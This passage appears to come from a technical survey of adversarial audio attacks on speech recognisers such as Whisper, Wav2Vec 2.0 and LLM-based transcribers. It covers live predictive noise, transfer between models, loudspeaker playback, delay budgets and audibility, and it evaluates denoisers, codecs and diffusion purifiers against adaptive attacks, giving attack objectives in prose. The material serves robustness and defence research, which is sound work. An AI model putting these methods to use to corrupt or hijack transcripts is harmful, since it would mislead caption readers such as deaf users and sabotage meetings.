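The results also suggest when a language model stops helping. It uses the surrounding words to correct an error, so most of those words need to be right. About a quarter of the characters were wrong under the loud random noise, and the language model removed a third of the word errors. Half of the characters were wrong under Camouflage and two-thirds under full PGD, which left the model few correct neighbouring words to use. However, these error levels came from different kinds of noise, so the comparison cannot establish the exact error rate at which the benefit ends.

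### Language built into the decoder

An encoder-decoder recogniser has no separate language score and no λ for engineers to adjust. Its decoder learns from transcribed speech how much to rely on the sound and how much on the text so far. Because it relies partly on that text, one wrong word can lead to several more.

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) compares the mistakes that attacked recognisers make. In one Portuguese example, the speaker says that the train reached the station ten minutes late. Under attack, Whisper wrote a credit to a group of volunteer subtitlers and thanked the audience for watching. Both sentences are fluent but unrelated to the audio. They resemble text that often appears in subtitle files, so the decoder seems to have fallen back on what it learned in training.

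CTC recognisers broke words into fragments instead. In a Polish example, three words came out as five pieces, which gives a WER of 167%. The Portuguese transcript, an invented subtitle credit, has a better WER of 100% because it contains fewer words than the speaker said. A blank screen would also score 100%, but a deaf person reading the captions would at least know that words were missing.

Nafez and colleagues computed this noise on finished recordings, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, so their results show how the recognisers fail, not what a live attacker can achieve. They attacked four publicly available recognisers, two of them Whisper models, and then tested the noise on private versions that they had trained further on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The noise raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. An organisation that adapts a public model therefore gets little protection from keeping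 the result secret.

### Noise trained on one recogniser and tested on another

Xie and colleagues tested whether noise trained against one recogniser, the surrogate, works on a different one. The attacker used the surrogate for every step, including transcribing the prefix, and changed nothing for the new target. The averages below cover all twelve combinations of prefix and delay. Clean speech gives a WER of about 2% on the two CTC recognisers and about 4% on Whisper-small.

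| Attack | Surrogate | Target | Average WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | Wav2Vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 11.3% | 19.1% |
| Semantic Gambit | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 8.4% | 12.0% |
| Universal perturbation | Wav2Vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 8.5% | 10.9% |
| Semantic Gambit | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Semantic Gambit | HuBERT | Whisper-small | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| True upcoming words | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | 4.5% | 5.3% |
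| Universal perturbation | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | 4.6% | 5.0% |

The noise kept roughly half of its effect when transferred between the CTC recognisers. In the strongest setting, HuBERT got more than half of the words in the target window wrong on the median utterance. But the universal perturbation, which is a fixed pattern, also transferred. At a delay of one second, the only tested delay that the full pipeline can meet, Semantic Gambit averaged 9.1% on HuBERT and the universal perturbation averaged 7.7%, so listening and forecasting added about 1.5 points.

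Noise trained against Wav2Vec 2.0 worked better on HuBERT than noise trained against HuBERT did on Wav2Vec 2.0. Xie and colleagues suggest that Wav2Vec 2.0's training gives it features that other recognisers share, while HuBERT's features are more specific to it, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this directly. Luck in training could explain part of the gap. With a two-second prefix and no delay, noise trained against HuBERT produced a WER of 25.2% on HuBERT and only 3.9% on Wav2Vec 2.0, a far steeper drop than at the other prefix lengths.

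All four attacks failed on Whisper-small. The average WER rose by at most about half a point, and the median WER within the target window was zero in every setting. Xie and colleagues did not report results for random noise of the same loudness on Whisper, so random noise might have caused a similar rise.

### Why did the noise fail on Whisper?

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to Whisper's architecture rather than to the attack, because the outcome stayed the same when they replaced the forecast with the true words, replaced the generator with a fixed pattern, or changed the surrogate. But every version of the noise came from one of two similar CTC recognisers, so the tests cannot show whether Whisper is robust or the noise is too specific to those two recognisers.

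They propose three causes in their main text, and an appendix exchanges one of them for another, which makes four in all.

Whisper's decoder may use context to override damaged sound, but this probably explains only some of the result, not most of it. A three-second window holds about eight words, and Whisper usually got all of them right. A language prior can help identify an unclear word, but it can't supply eight words in a row from context alone, so most of the sound must have reached the decoder in usable form.

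Whisper takes the energy in frequency bands as input and outputs pieces of words, while Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn features from raw samples and output single letters. Noise tuned to the learned features might barely change the energy in those bands. This explanation fits the results better than the first, and researchers could test it by trying the noise on a CTC recogniser that uses frequency bands.

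Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, which makes it resistant to random noise. Adversarial noise designed for a very different network may affect it in much the same way as random noise. But attacks transferred poorly between designs even before Whisper existed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and an encoder-decoder recogniser.

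**Whisper can use clean speech on both sides of the noise** because its encoder reads up to 30 seconds at once. This context cannot be enough on its own to prevent errors, because Wav2Vec 2.0 also had it and still made many.

### Noise made for Whisper

Whisper performs poorly when an attacker tailors the noise to it. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) had full access to the model and ran 200 rounds of PGD on each of 75 LibriSpeech utterances.

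| Whisper model | Parameters | Clean WER | WER at 40 dB | WER at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Base | 74 million | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Small | 244 million | 2.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

At 40 dB the noise has a hundredth of the energy that Xie and colleagues allowed. Their noise barely affected Whisper-small, but this fainter noise made it get most words wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but even the largest got a third of the words wrong.

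Olivier and Raj ran the same attack on an encoder-decoder recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech. Its WER at 40 dB was 63.2%, almost the same as Whisper-small's. Under random noise as loud as the speech, Whisper-small had a much lower WER, 52.0% compared with 89.1%. Whisper's very large training set protected it from random noise but not from the attack.

Other work also suggests that which recogniser looks safer depends on the attack. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), undefended Whisper had a WER of 38.5% under attack and undefended Wav2Vec 2.0 had 10.1%, the reverse of the order that Xie and colleagues found.

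Olivier and Raj's attack could not run live because it took about two minutes to compute for a typical utterance on Whisper's medium model. But noise fixed in advance can disrupt two decisions that Whisper makes.

Some attacks make the recogniser stop transcribing. Raina and colleagues designed short audio segments to silence Whisper in this way. In a later comparison, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), these segments gave Whisper-small a word error rate of 99.5% on LibriSpeech.

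The other is the choice of language. Unless the user sets the language, multilingual Whisper models identify it first and then write text in that language. Olivier and Raj computed a single 30-second pattern that makes the medium model mistake other languages for Serbian. At an SNR of almost 40 dB, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in all the languages they tested. They optimised it on 70 sentences and tested it on different ones. Captioning software can avoid this attack by fixing the language in advance, though a service for multilingual meetings may not be able to.

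The decoder's dependence on the text it has already written may also help an attacker who wants it to produce a particular sentence. Olivier and Raj found that the first token was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss. The multilingual models then wrote the chosen sentence for 53% to 82% of 17 recordings. A plausible reason is that the prior makes the rest of the attacker's sentence more likely once the first wrong token is in place.

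An encoder-decoder design therefore does not guarantee safety. Nobody has yet shown that a generator like Semantic Gambit's would work when trained against Whisper, and Xie and colleagues leave that test to future work. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that noise trained only on Wav2Vec 2.0 or HuBERT does almost nothing to Whisper-small.

### Larger language models have not solved the problem

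Recognisers built on large language models have a much stronger prior than Whisper. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked several of these systems through the encoder alone. Write f for a surrogate encoder. They looked for

the δ that minimises the sum of similarity(f(x), f(x + δ)) over several surrogates f,

with penalties for noise that people would notice. The surrogates included HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and an encoder built for speech synthesis. The attack never uses a transcript or a language model. It only tries to make the encoders represent the attacked speech as something different from the original.

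The results below are for clear English readings by one speaker. The SNR was about 16 dB, so the noise had a little over twice the energy that Xie and colleagues allowed.

| Target | Clean WER | WER with random noise | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (encoder used as a surrogate) | 2.1% | 2.2% | 111.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
| iFlytek's service | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% |
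| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| Doubao's service | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% |

The same noise gave HuBERT a WER of 156.9%. One sound can therefore mislead both a recogniser that learns from raw samples and one that uses frequency bands. Zhang and colleagues also isolated a single direction of change that the surrogates shared. On 30 samples, noise along that direction alone gave HuBERT a WER of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack. Noise made only for Wav2Vec 2.0 may not exploit such shared weaknesses because it is not trained to do so.

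On Qwen2-Audio, which answers questions about audio as well as transcribing it, the WER rose from 3.0% to 97.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that once the encoder's output is wrong, a stronger language model can hardly recover the meaning. Their evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues note that Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder, so the attacker already had a very similar encoder. Qwen3-ASR is also built on a language model, but its WER was only 27.4%. A fair test would keep the encoder and the noise the same and change only the language model.

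Zhang and colleagues' attack is also far from usable on live speech. It needs the whole recording, takes 21.8 seconds of computing for each second of speech, and depends on exact timing. On HuBERT, noise that gave a WER of 193% gave only 14% when they shifted it in time, not much more than the 10% from random noise of equal energy. An attacker therefore could not compute this noise for one stretch of speech and play it over the next. Training a predictive generator against the same mixture of encoders would be more promising.

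### The target can read past the noise

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the causal constraint applies only to the attacker. They give the recogniser the complete utterance, including the clean speech after the target window. In a ten-second utterance with noise from 1.66 to 4.66 seconds, Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper can both use more than five seconds of clean speech after the noise.

A streaming recogniser has far less later audio to use. NVIDIA's Nemotron uses at most 13 later frames (1.04 seconds) with its longest chunk and none with its shortest. Even with the longest chunk, all of the later audio is noisy too for any word in roughly the first two seconds of the noise. Xie and colleagues' results are a better guide to the stored transcript in a two-pass system, where a second model processes the finished recording, than to live captions.

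They do offer one result as evidence that context helps a recogniser recover. With a two-second prefix, the noise raised the WER by at least 10 points on 91.2% of utterances with 6 to 15 words, but on only 74.9% of longer ones. This gap could arise without any recovery, because the noise covers three seconds of every utterance, while longer utterances need more errors to reach the 10-point threshold. A 12-word utterance needs two extra errors, and a 30-word utterance needs three.

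Designers also have to control how look-ahead adds up across the network's layers. If each of 12 layers uses 80 milliseconds of later audio, the last layer depends on almost a second of it. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (Jia, Tamm and Van hamme, 2026) describes an encoder whose total look-ahead stays fixed however many layers it has. For each token, the decoder either commits or waits for more audio. On clean LibriSpeech readings, this system had a WER of 6.5% at a median delay of 306 milliseconds, while a system that always waits for one extra chunk needed 860 milliseconds for the same accuracy.

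Selective waiting might help under attack, because the recogniser could wait longer when noise makes a word uncertain. But it could also let an attacker delay the captions, even if every word came out right, by adding noise that keeps the recogniser's confidence low. Capping the wait would limit the delay but bring back some of the errors. Jia and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### What less look-ahead might do

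A search found no attacks on streaming transducers or on recognisers with limited look-ahead. Lu and colleagues used universal noise to attack a transducer, but they compared designs rather than amounts of look-ahead. Later audio could affect the damage in at least three ways, each of which would produce errors in different places.

| If later audio matters because | then a shorter look-ahead should bring |
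|---|---|
| clean speech after the noise helps to repair the words under it | more errors in the target window |
| noise disturbs the recogniser's reading of earlier words | fewer errors before the target window |
| the recogniser relies on its language prior when the sound is unclear | more fluent wrong words, some of them after the noise ends |

Without an attack, short chunks reduce Nemotron's accuracy proportionally more on recorded meetings than on audiobook readings. This gives some support to the idea of repair, because later audio seems to help more when the sound is hard to make out. However, meetings also differ from audiobooks in vocabulary and speaking style.

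Damage to earlier words may have contributed to the high WER that Neural Voice Camouflage causes on complete utterances. Such damage could not occur in a recogniser that has no look-ahead and never revises its output.

*Improving RNN-Transducers with Acoustic LookAhead* (Unni, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) offers indirect evidence that noise could make a recogniser rely more on its language prior. It reports that transducers sometimes write several words in a row that have no basis in the sound, and attributes this to a design that processes sound and text separately and combines them only in a small final network. Letting the text side use some of the upcoming audio reduced the WER by a relative 5% to 20%. The study did not test adversarial noise, but noise that makes the sound uninformative could plausibly cause more of these invented words.

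These effects could partly cancel out, so a single WER for the whole utterance would not reveal them. Nemotron would suit a direct test because users can change its chunk size without retraining it. An experimenter could train noise against it at each of the four sizes, with several random seeds, and count the errors before, during and after the target window. The counts should use the words as they first appear on screen, since later revisions would hide mistakes that live-caption readers have already seen.

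## Playing the perturbation in a room

An attacker who controls the audio on its way to the recogniser, for example through malicious software on a caller's computer, can mix the noise in digitally. Apart from any compression in the call, the recogniser receives exactly the x + δ that the attacker planned. An attacker without that access has to play the noise through a loudspeaker and let it mix with the speech in the air. This delays the noise, and the loudspeaker and the room change it before it reaches the target's microphone.

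Xie and colleagues tested Semantic Gambit only by digital mixing and left loudspeaker tests to future work. Its error rates therefore apply to an attacker with access to the audio stream.

### Adding up the delays

An attack through a loudspeaker has five sources of delay:

1. The speech takes about 3 milliseconds per metre to reach the attacker's microphone.
2. The recording software delivers sound in blocks, so the attacker may have to wait for a block to fill.
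3. The attacker's program computes the noise.
4. The playback software holds sound in a buffer to prevent gaps.
5. The noise takes another 3 milliseconds per metre to reach the target's microphone.

The speech also needs time to reach the target's microphone, which gives the attacker a few milliseconds back. Write a for the distance in metres from the talker to the attacker's microphone, b for the distance from the loudspeaker to the target's microphone, and c for the distance from the talker to the target's microphone. The total delay is then

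recording + computing + playback + 3 · (a + b − c) milliseconds.

Suppose the attacker's laptop is 2 metres from the talker and 3 metres from a conference microphone, which is 1 metre from the talker. The sound's travel then adds 12 milliseconds of delay. A recording block of 60 milliseconds is realistic, since the system in *DarkStream* (2025) for disguising a voice during live speech uses chunks of that length. The playback buffer of 40 milliseconds is a guess.

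| Source of delay | Text-free generator | Semantic Gambit |
|---|---|---|
| Recording block, at most | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Computing | 3 ms | 663 ms |
| Playback buffer | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Sound travel | 12 ms | 12 ms |
| Total | 115 ms | 775 ms |

On these figures, Semantic Gambit would narrowly meet the one-second delay that Xie and colleagues tested. A Bluetooth loudspeaker can add around 200 milliseconds, which would bring the total to 1,041 milliseconds with the slowest computing time that Xie and colleagues measured, 729 milliseconds. The half-second that Chiquier and colleagues allowed seems longer than wired equipment needs. A text-free attacker could start after just over a tenth of a second, much sooner than the shortest nonzero delay in Xie and colleagues' tests.

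### How a room changes the noise

Sound reaches a microphone directly and also as echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. The target's microphone records

w = r ∗ x + q ∗ δ + background sound,

where r describes the path from the talker and q describes the path from the loudspeaker, including the loudspeaker's own distortions. The asterisk stands for convolution, which adds up the copies of a sound that arrive at different times and strengths. Engineers call r and q impulse responses, because each is what the microphone would record after a single sharp click.

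Even one echo can distort a computed noise. Suppose the echo has half the amplitude of the direct sound and arrives 9 milliseconds later, after travelling about 3 metres farther. At 1,000 hertz, the delay is nine cycles, so the echo reinforces the direct sound and raises its amplitude by half. At 1,056 hertz, the delay is nine and a half cycles, so the echo cancels half of the direct sound. If the two tones left the loudspeaker equally strong, the first arrives with three times the amplitude of the second. A real room has thousands of echoes, and they change when someone moves the loudspeaker. Small loudspeakers also reproduce low frequencies poorly.

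The usual remedy is to train the noise on many rooms at once, so that it cannot depend on the details of any one of them. The attacker looks for

the δ that maximises the average of L(M(x + q ∗ δ), y) over many recordings x and many impulse responses q.

A predictive attacker could train its generator on the same average. Fully realistic training would also apply a room impulse response to the speech, different from the perturbation's because the talker and the loudspeaker are in different places.

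In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) tested which parts of such training matter. The attack altered a finished recording so that Wav2Vec 2.0 would transcribe it as a sentence the attacker chose. Training used more than 700 simulated rooms with varied wall, loudspeaker and microphone positions. It also included random time shifts and a filter that imitates the limited frequency range of ordinary equipment. Protopopov played each altered recording ten times through a portable loudspeaker into a laptop's microphone. The WER in these results appears to count differences from the attacker's sentence, so a low figure means the attack worked.

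| Training | Exact matches in ten playbacks | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 4 | 9% |
| No frequency filter | 2 | 20% |
| No time shifts | 1 | 24% |
| No simulated rooms | 0 | 87% |

With only ten playbacks per version, the difference between four matches and one or two could be chance. Leaving out the simulated rooms had a much clearer effect, because the recogniser then output almost nothing the attacker wanted. The full version took 11.5 hours to compute for one recording, so a live attacker would have to do this training in advance.

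Noise fixed in advance can work well in a room if it is trained under varied acoustic conditions. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) computed sounds of about one second that an attacker plays before the talker begins. They trained these sounds with 271 measured impulse responses, random frequency limits, background noise, and up to two seconds of silence on either side. Some of the sounds insert a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript, and others replace the whole transcript. When played through a loudspeaker, the inserting sounds succeeded in 91.5% of attempts and the replacing sounds in 89.5%. In digital tests, which used different phrases, the rates were 97.6% and 93.4%.

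These sounds can affect the transcript more easily than the noise of a predictive attack can, because they don't compete with speech playing at the same time. Liu and colleagues also made sounds that degrade the transcript without targeting a particular text, which is closer to what Semantic Gambit does. These gave an average WER of 118% on encoder-decoder recognisers in digital tests, but Liu and colleagues did not test them in a room.

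### Tests with real loudspeakers

Chiquier and colleagues tested predictive noise in a room by playing Neural Voice Camouflage through loudspeakers near a person speaking and recording the mixture with a separate device. They did this in two different areas and played white noise with twice the amplitude for comparison. They conclude that the attack "generalizes well to real-world settings". Their few example recordings show that it can work in a room, but they give no error rate over a test set, so how often it works is unclear.

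They left room acoustics out of the training because, they said, strong echoes already defeat the best recognisers. That may have been true of DeepSpeech, but it is a weak reason, because the noise is needed only where echoes don't already ruin the transcript, and there it has to work despite them. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, unaltered speech that phones re-recorded from a loudspeaker had a WER of only 7.45%, so a recogniser can transcribe speech accurately in at least some rooms.

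The same test gave a WER of 78.23% for speech that an attacker had altered before playing it. The 7.45% control shows that playback and re-recording caused few of these errors. But the altered speech was a finished recording played from one loudspeaker, so the noise and the speech took the same path and stayed aligned. A live attacker's loudspeaker is in a different place from the talker, and its noise has to arrive at the right time. Even when the attack sound is played separately, a test can set its timing in advance. *GhostWord* (2026), which studies recognisers with a hidden response to a trigger sound, played the trigger at the times used in the digital experiment.

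Jin and colleagues' loudspeaker test of AudioShield is harder to interpret because it had no control. They played the altered speech to three voice assistants, took the best of three playbacks, and counted an attempt as successful if the assistant got at least half of the characters wrong. Across the assistants, AudioShield succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts at 10 centimetres, 22 at 20 centimetres and 16 at half a metre. An older fixed noise pattern, mixed into the speech before playback, succeeded in 12, 12 and 8 attempts at the same distances.

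One of those assistants made more errors under the older pattern at 20 centimetres than at 10. Jin and colleagues attribute the extra errors to background noise in the room. If so, that noise caused some of the errors counted towards the attacks, and results for unaltered speech at each distance would show how many. A convincing test of a predictive attack would need the same control. An experimenter could play a standard test set from one loudspeaker and the attacker's noise from another, at several distances, and report the WER with and without the attacker's noise.

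### Setting the volume for speech not yet heard

Both studies of predictive noise limit its loudness relative to the speech, but in a room the attacker cannot measure either sound at the target's microphone. In open air, sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Suppose the noise one metre from its loudspeaker is 20 dB quieter than the speech one metre from the talker. The SNR would then be 32 dB at a microphone half a metre from the talker and 2 metres from the loudspeaker, and 8 dB if those distances were swapped. Echoes make the loss smaller indoors, but the attacker's position could still easily change the SNR by several decibels.

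The causal constraint adds another source of error, because the attacker has to estimate the energy of speech it has not yet heard. When Xie and colleagues checked these estimates, about one in ten was off by more than 3.4 dB. They suggest that an attacker could instead fix the loudspeaker's volume beforehand, but then the SNR would rise and fall with the loudness of the talker's voice.

An error of this size matters, though it would not stop an attack. Chiquier and colleagues found that the WER rose roughly in line with the noise's amplitude until the noise reached about 2% of the speech's peak. Playing the noise 3.4 dB too quietly would therefore do noticeably less damage, while playing it too loudly by the same amount would make it easier to hear. Not knowing where the target's microphone is could cause a much larger error.

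### Hiding noise under future speech

The causal constraint also makes it harder to hide the noise from people. A loud tone can make a fainter tone of similar frequency inaudible, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. Attackers who have the complete recording can calculate, for each moment and frequency, how loud the noise can be before a listener would hear it. Protopopov added a penalty for any noise above this threshold:

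loss = error against the attacker's sentence + λ · (amount of noise above the threshold).

A live attacker cannot calculate the threshold because it depends on the speech that will overlap the noise. An attacker might put noise at 500 hertz, expecting a vowel with strong energy there. If the talker says an "s" instead, most of the speech energy is at much higher frequencies and the noise is exposed. If the talker pauses, nothing covers the noise. A loud sound can also hide a faint one that follows it, but only for about a fifth of a second, and Semantic Gambit takes more than three times that long to compute its noise. The attacker could still shape the noise to resemble the talker's average voice, as measured from the prefix, but this would not help during pauses.

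Masking has not made loudspeaker attacks inaudible, even when the attacker has the complete recording. Raising λ made Protopopov's noise less noticeable, but listeners still heard it. With the higher λ, exact matches also rose from none to four in ten, perhaps because the optimisation ran for 11.5 hours instead of one.

Liu and colleagues try to make their sounds unremarkable instead of inaudible. They start the optimisation from a phone notification or a car horn and keep the result close to that sound. This disguise does not depend on what anyone says, so the causal constraint does not weaken it. It would suit a short sound better than three seconds of continuous noise, and frequent use would draw attention.

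### Do people notice?

Noise at an SNR of 20 dB may be audible in a quiet room. Conversational speech is about 60 dB at one metre, so the noise would be about 40 dB. In their tests of AudioShield, Jin and colleagues list what appear to be background sound levels of 40.2 dB for a bedroom, 38.4 dB for a meeting room and 51.3 dB outdoors. The attacker's noise would be about as loud as the background indoors, and people might hear it when the talker pauses. They would be less likely to hear it outdoors.

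Xie and colleagues did not test their noise on listeners. Chiquier and colleagues asked people to transcribe speech with and without Camouflage, and the listeners made 4% more errors with it. The researchers don't give the number of listeners or make clear whether the 4% is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. The result suggests that people can still follow the speech, but it doesn't show whether they notice the noise, because people can transcribe speech accurately despite noise they can hear.

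Ratings of sound quality are a better guide to what people notice. In a survey by Jin and colleagues, 49 people rated clips from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Three attacks that add a fixed noise pattern scored between 1.16 and 1.56, and AudioShield scored 2.91. Clean speech scored about 4 on an automated rating that uses the same scale. Listeners would have known at once that something was wrong with the fixed-noise clips. But the attacks in the survey had their own loudness limits, so the scores don't show how noise at 20 dB would sound.

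How much it matters that people can hear the noise depends on who is playing it. People using Camouflage to keep a conversation private can tell everyone in the room what the sound is and choose a volume they can tolerate. A saboteur at a public meeting needs the audience to ignore the noise or blame it on the sound system. If the saboteur can add the noise to the recogniser's copy of the audio alone, nobody in the room hears it.

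## Cleaning the audio and hardening the recogniser

The operator of a recogniser can clean the audio before transcribing it, or train the recogniser to tolerate adversarial noise. Either way, a live system must work on sound that is still arriving, with well under a second to spare. The same methods would help an eavesdropper transcribe a speaker who plays noise for privacy.

Xie and colleagues report no tests of Semantic Gambit against defences and leave "adaptive defenders" to future work. The most direct evidence on live attacks comes from Chiquier and colleagues, who tested Neural Voice Camouflage against a denoiser and against a hardened recogniser. Evidence on the other defences comes from tests that used noise computed on finished recordings.

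### Noise computed with the defence in mind

Most defences do well against old noise, meaning noise that an attacker computed without taking the defence into account. Such noise depends on fine details of the waveform, and almost any processing disturbs them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker recomputes the noise with a copy of the defence in place. Write C for the cleaning step. The attacker then looks for

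the δ that maximises L(M(C(x + δ)), y), instead of L(M(x + δ), y).

Some defences make the gradient hard to compute. If C rounds its input, a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run C normally but compute the gradient as if C had left the sound unchanged. If C adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over several random draws. Olivier and Raj (2021) used both techniques to attack their own defence in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, with 16 draws for each step.

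A live attacker can adapt to a defence in advance by training its noise generator with the defence in place. The trained generator runs as fast as before, so this adds no time during the attack. However, the attacker needs a copy of the defence, or something similar enough to train on.

### A denoiser removes half of the added errors

A denoiser is a neural network that takes in noisy speech and outputs an estimate of the speech alone. Chiquier and colleagues placed one in front of DeepSpeech and retrained their generator against the two together. Separately, they hardened DeepSpeech by adversarial training, in which it is trained on attacked speech with the correct transcripts. The table gives the WER in each case.

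| Noise | No defence | Denoiser | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 12.1% | 18.7% |
| Random, more than 12 times the attack's amplitude | 47.1% | 12.2% | 19.3% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 80.2% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Full PGD | 100.9% | 28.0% | 82.8% |

The denoiser removed nearly all the effect of loud random noise, but Camouflage still made the recogniser get almost half the words wrong. Testing the denoiser on random noise alone would therefore have overstated its protection. Camouflage noise resembles the energy bands of vowels, so a network trained to preserve speech may preserve some of the noise too. There is no result for Camouflage noise made without the denoiser in mind, so we cannot tell how much the retraining helped the attacker.

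The 28.0% for full PGD shows that even an adaptive test can make a defence look stronger than it is. PGD used the complete recording and optimised the noise through the denoiser for 30 rounds, but it did less damage than a generator that received only past speech, so it evidently failed to find effective noise.

The denoiser raised WER on clean speech by only 0.8 points. But these tests used finished recordings, and a live system needs a denoiser that works with little or no audio from beyond the point it is cleaning. Such denoisers exist, though they may remove less noise.

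### Filters, compression and neural codecs

A low-pass filter removes high frequencies and needs almost no computation or later audio. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) suggests that such a filter could protect Whisper from noise that suppresses part of its transcript. An adaptive attacker could confine the noise to the frequencies that the filter keeps. The vowel-like noise of Camouflage probably lies in that range already. *De-AntiFake* (2025), which studies noise meant to prevent voice cloning, describes filtering, compression and smoothing as easy to use but not effective.

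Compression formats such as MP3 and Opus discard detail that listeners hardly notice, which may include some of the attacker's noise. A neural codec compresses more selectively:

1. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector.
2. The codec replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook.
3. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, a third approximates what is left after that, and so on.
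4. A decoder turns the sum of the chosen entries back into sound.

Rounding to the nearest codebook entry can erase a small change or enlarge it. Suppose a codebook for single numbers contains 0, 1 and 2, and the noise adds 0.2. A value of 1.1 becomes 1.3, which still rounds to 1. A value of 1.45 becomes 1.65, which rounds to 2 instead of 1.

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* tested codecs placed before the base version of Whisper, which had a WER of 5.3% on clean speech without a codec. The columns give the noise limit as a share of the speech's peak. For comparison, Camouflage uses a limit of 0.8%.

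| Defence | Old noise, 0.1% | Adaptive noise, 0.5% | Adaptive noise, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | 38.5% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 104.7% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 32.6% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 7.0% | 10.8% |

The neural codecs may protect less well than their excellent results here suggest, because the adaptive attack was weak. Adaptive noise with a limit of 0.5% did less damage through these codecs than old noise with a limit of 0.1%, even though an attacker allowed the louder noise could have reused the quieter noise. The adaptive attack treated the rounding step as if it did nothing, and the study found that this barely raised the recogniser's loss.

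The study therefore built a better attack. While computing the noise, it replaced the nearest codebook entry with a weighted blend of all the entries, in which an entry at distance d from the vector has a weight proportional to

exp(−d² / τ),

where τ here is a temperature that controls how sharply the blend favours the nearest entry. The attacker lowers τ as it goes, so the blend gradually approaches true rounding. Tested against the real codecs, this noise did substantially more damage when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. It also largely removed the apparent advantage of a moderate number. The study does not claim that this is the worst possible attack.

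Compression can also do more harm than the noise. With Wav2Vec 2.0, old noise at 0.1% gave a WER of 10.1% without a defence, 17.5% with MP3 and 16.7% with Opus. Both formats ran at very low bitrates, which would also have damaged the speech. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes lossy compression as an attack surface. Its attacker alters the speech in a codec's internal code, so the changes survive compression. A live attacker cannot edit the code of words nobody has spoken yet, but could train its generator through the codec.

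A neural codec could be fast enough for a live system, because this kind of processing already fits within a conversation. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tested defences for a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The model's codec follows Mimi's design and produces one set of codes every 80 milliseconds.

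### Diffusion-based purification

A purifier tries to drown the attacker's noise in random noise and then remove both. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced a purifier called AudioPure, which needs no retraining of the recogniser. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic sound in small steps. AudioPure first mixes the input x with random noise ε, here meaning noise with a standard deviation of 1:

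noisy input = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps grows. The network then removes the noise in the same number of steps.

In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) applied this method to whole sentences. Their attacker computed noise to make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence. The table gives the results for recordings of six to seven seconds, with running times on a consumer graphics processor.

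| Noising steps | CER, clean speech | CER, attacked speech | Attacker's sentence appears | Purifier's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 75.3% | 94.3% | none |
| 1 | 26.0% | 64.4% | 0.03% | 1.67 s |
| 2 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 0% | not listed |
| 5 | 52.5% | 55.6% | 0% | 4.84 s |

Kühne and colleagues conclude that two purification steps are a complete defence, because the attacker's sentence never appears in the transcript. But 60% of the characters are still wrong, so an attacker who only wanted to spoil the captions would succeed. The attacker also computed the noise without the purifier, so an attack that took the purifier into account might do better.

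The purifier harms clean speech because it adds loud noise. In their settings, a is about 0.9997 after two steps, so the added noise has an RMS amplitude of about 0.017. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, the SNR is about 9 dB. An attacker's noise at an SNR of 20 dB would have less than a third of the amplitude of the purifier's noise. A modern recogniser would probably cope better than DeepSpeech with the remaining noise.

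Purification also needs too much later audio for live use. The network has 36 layers, and each layer combines a sample with one before it and one after it. The distance to those samples doubles from 1 to 2,048 over twelve layers, and the pattern occurs three times. Added up, the output can depend on

3 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048) = 12,285 later samples,

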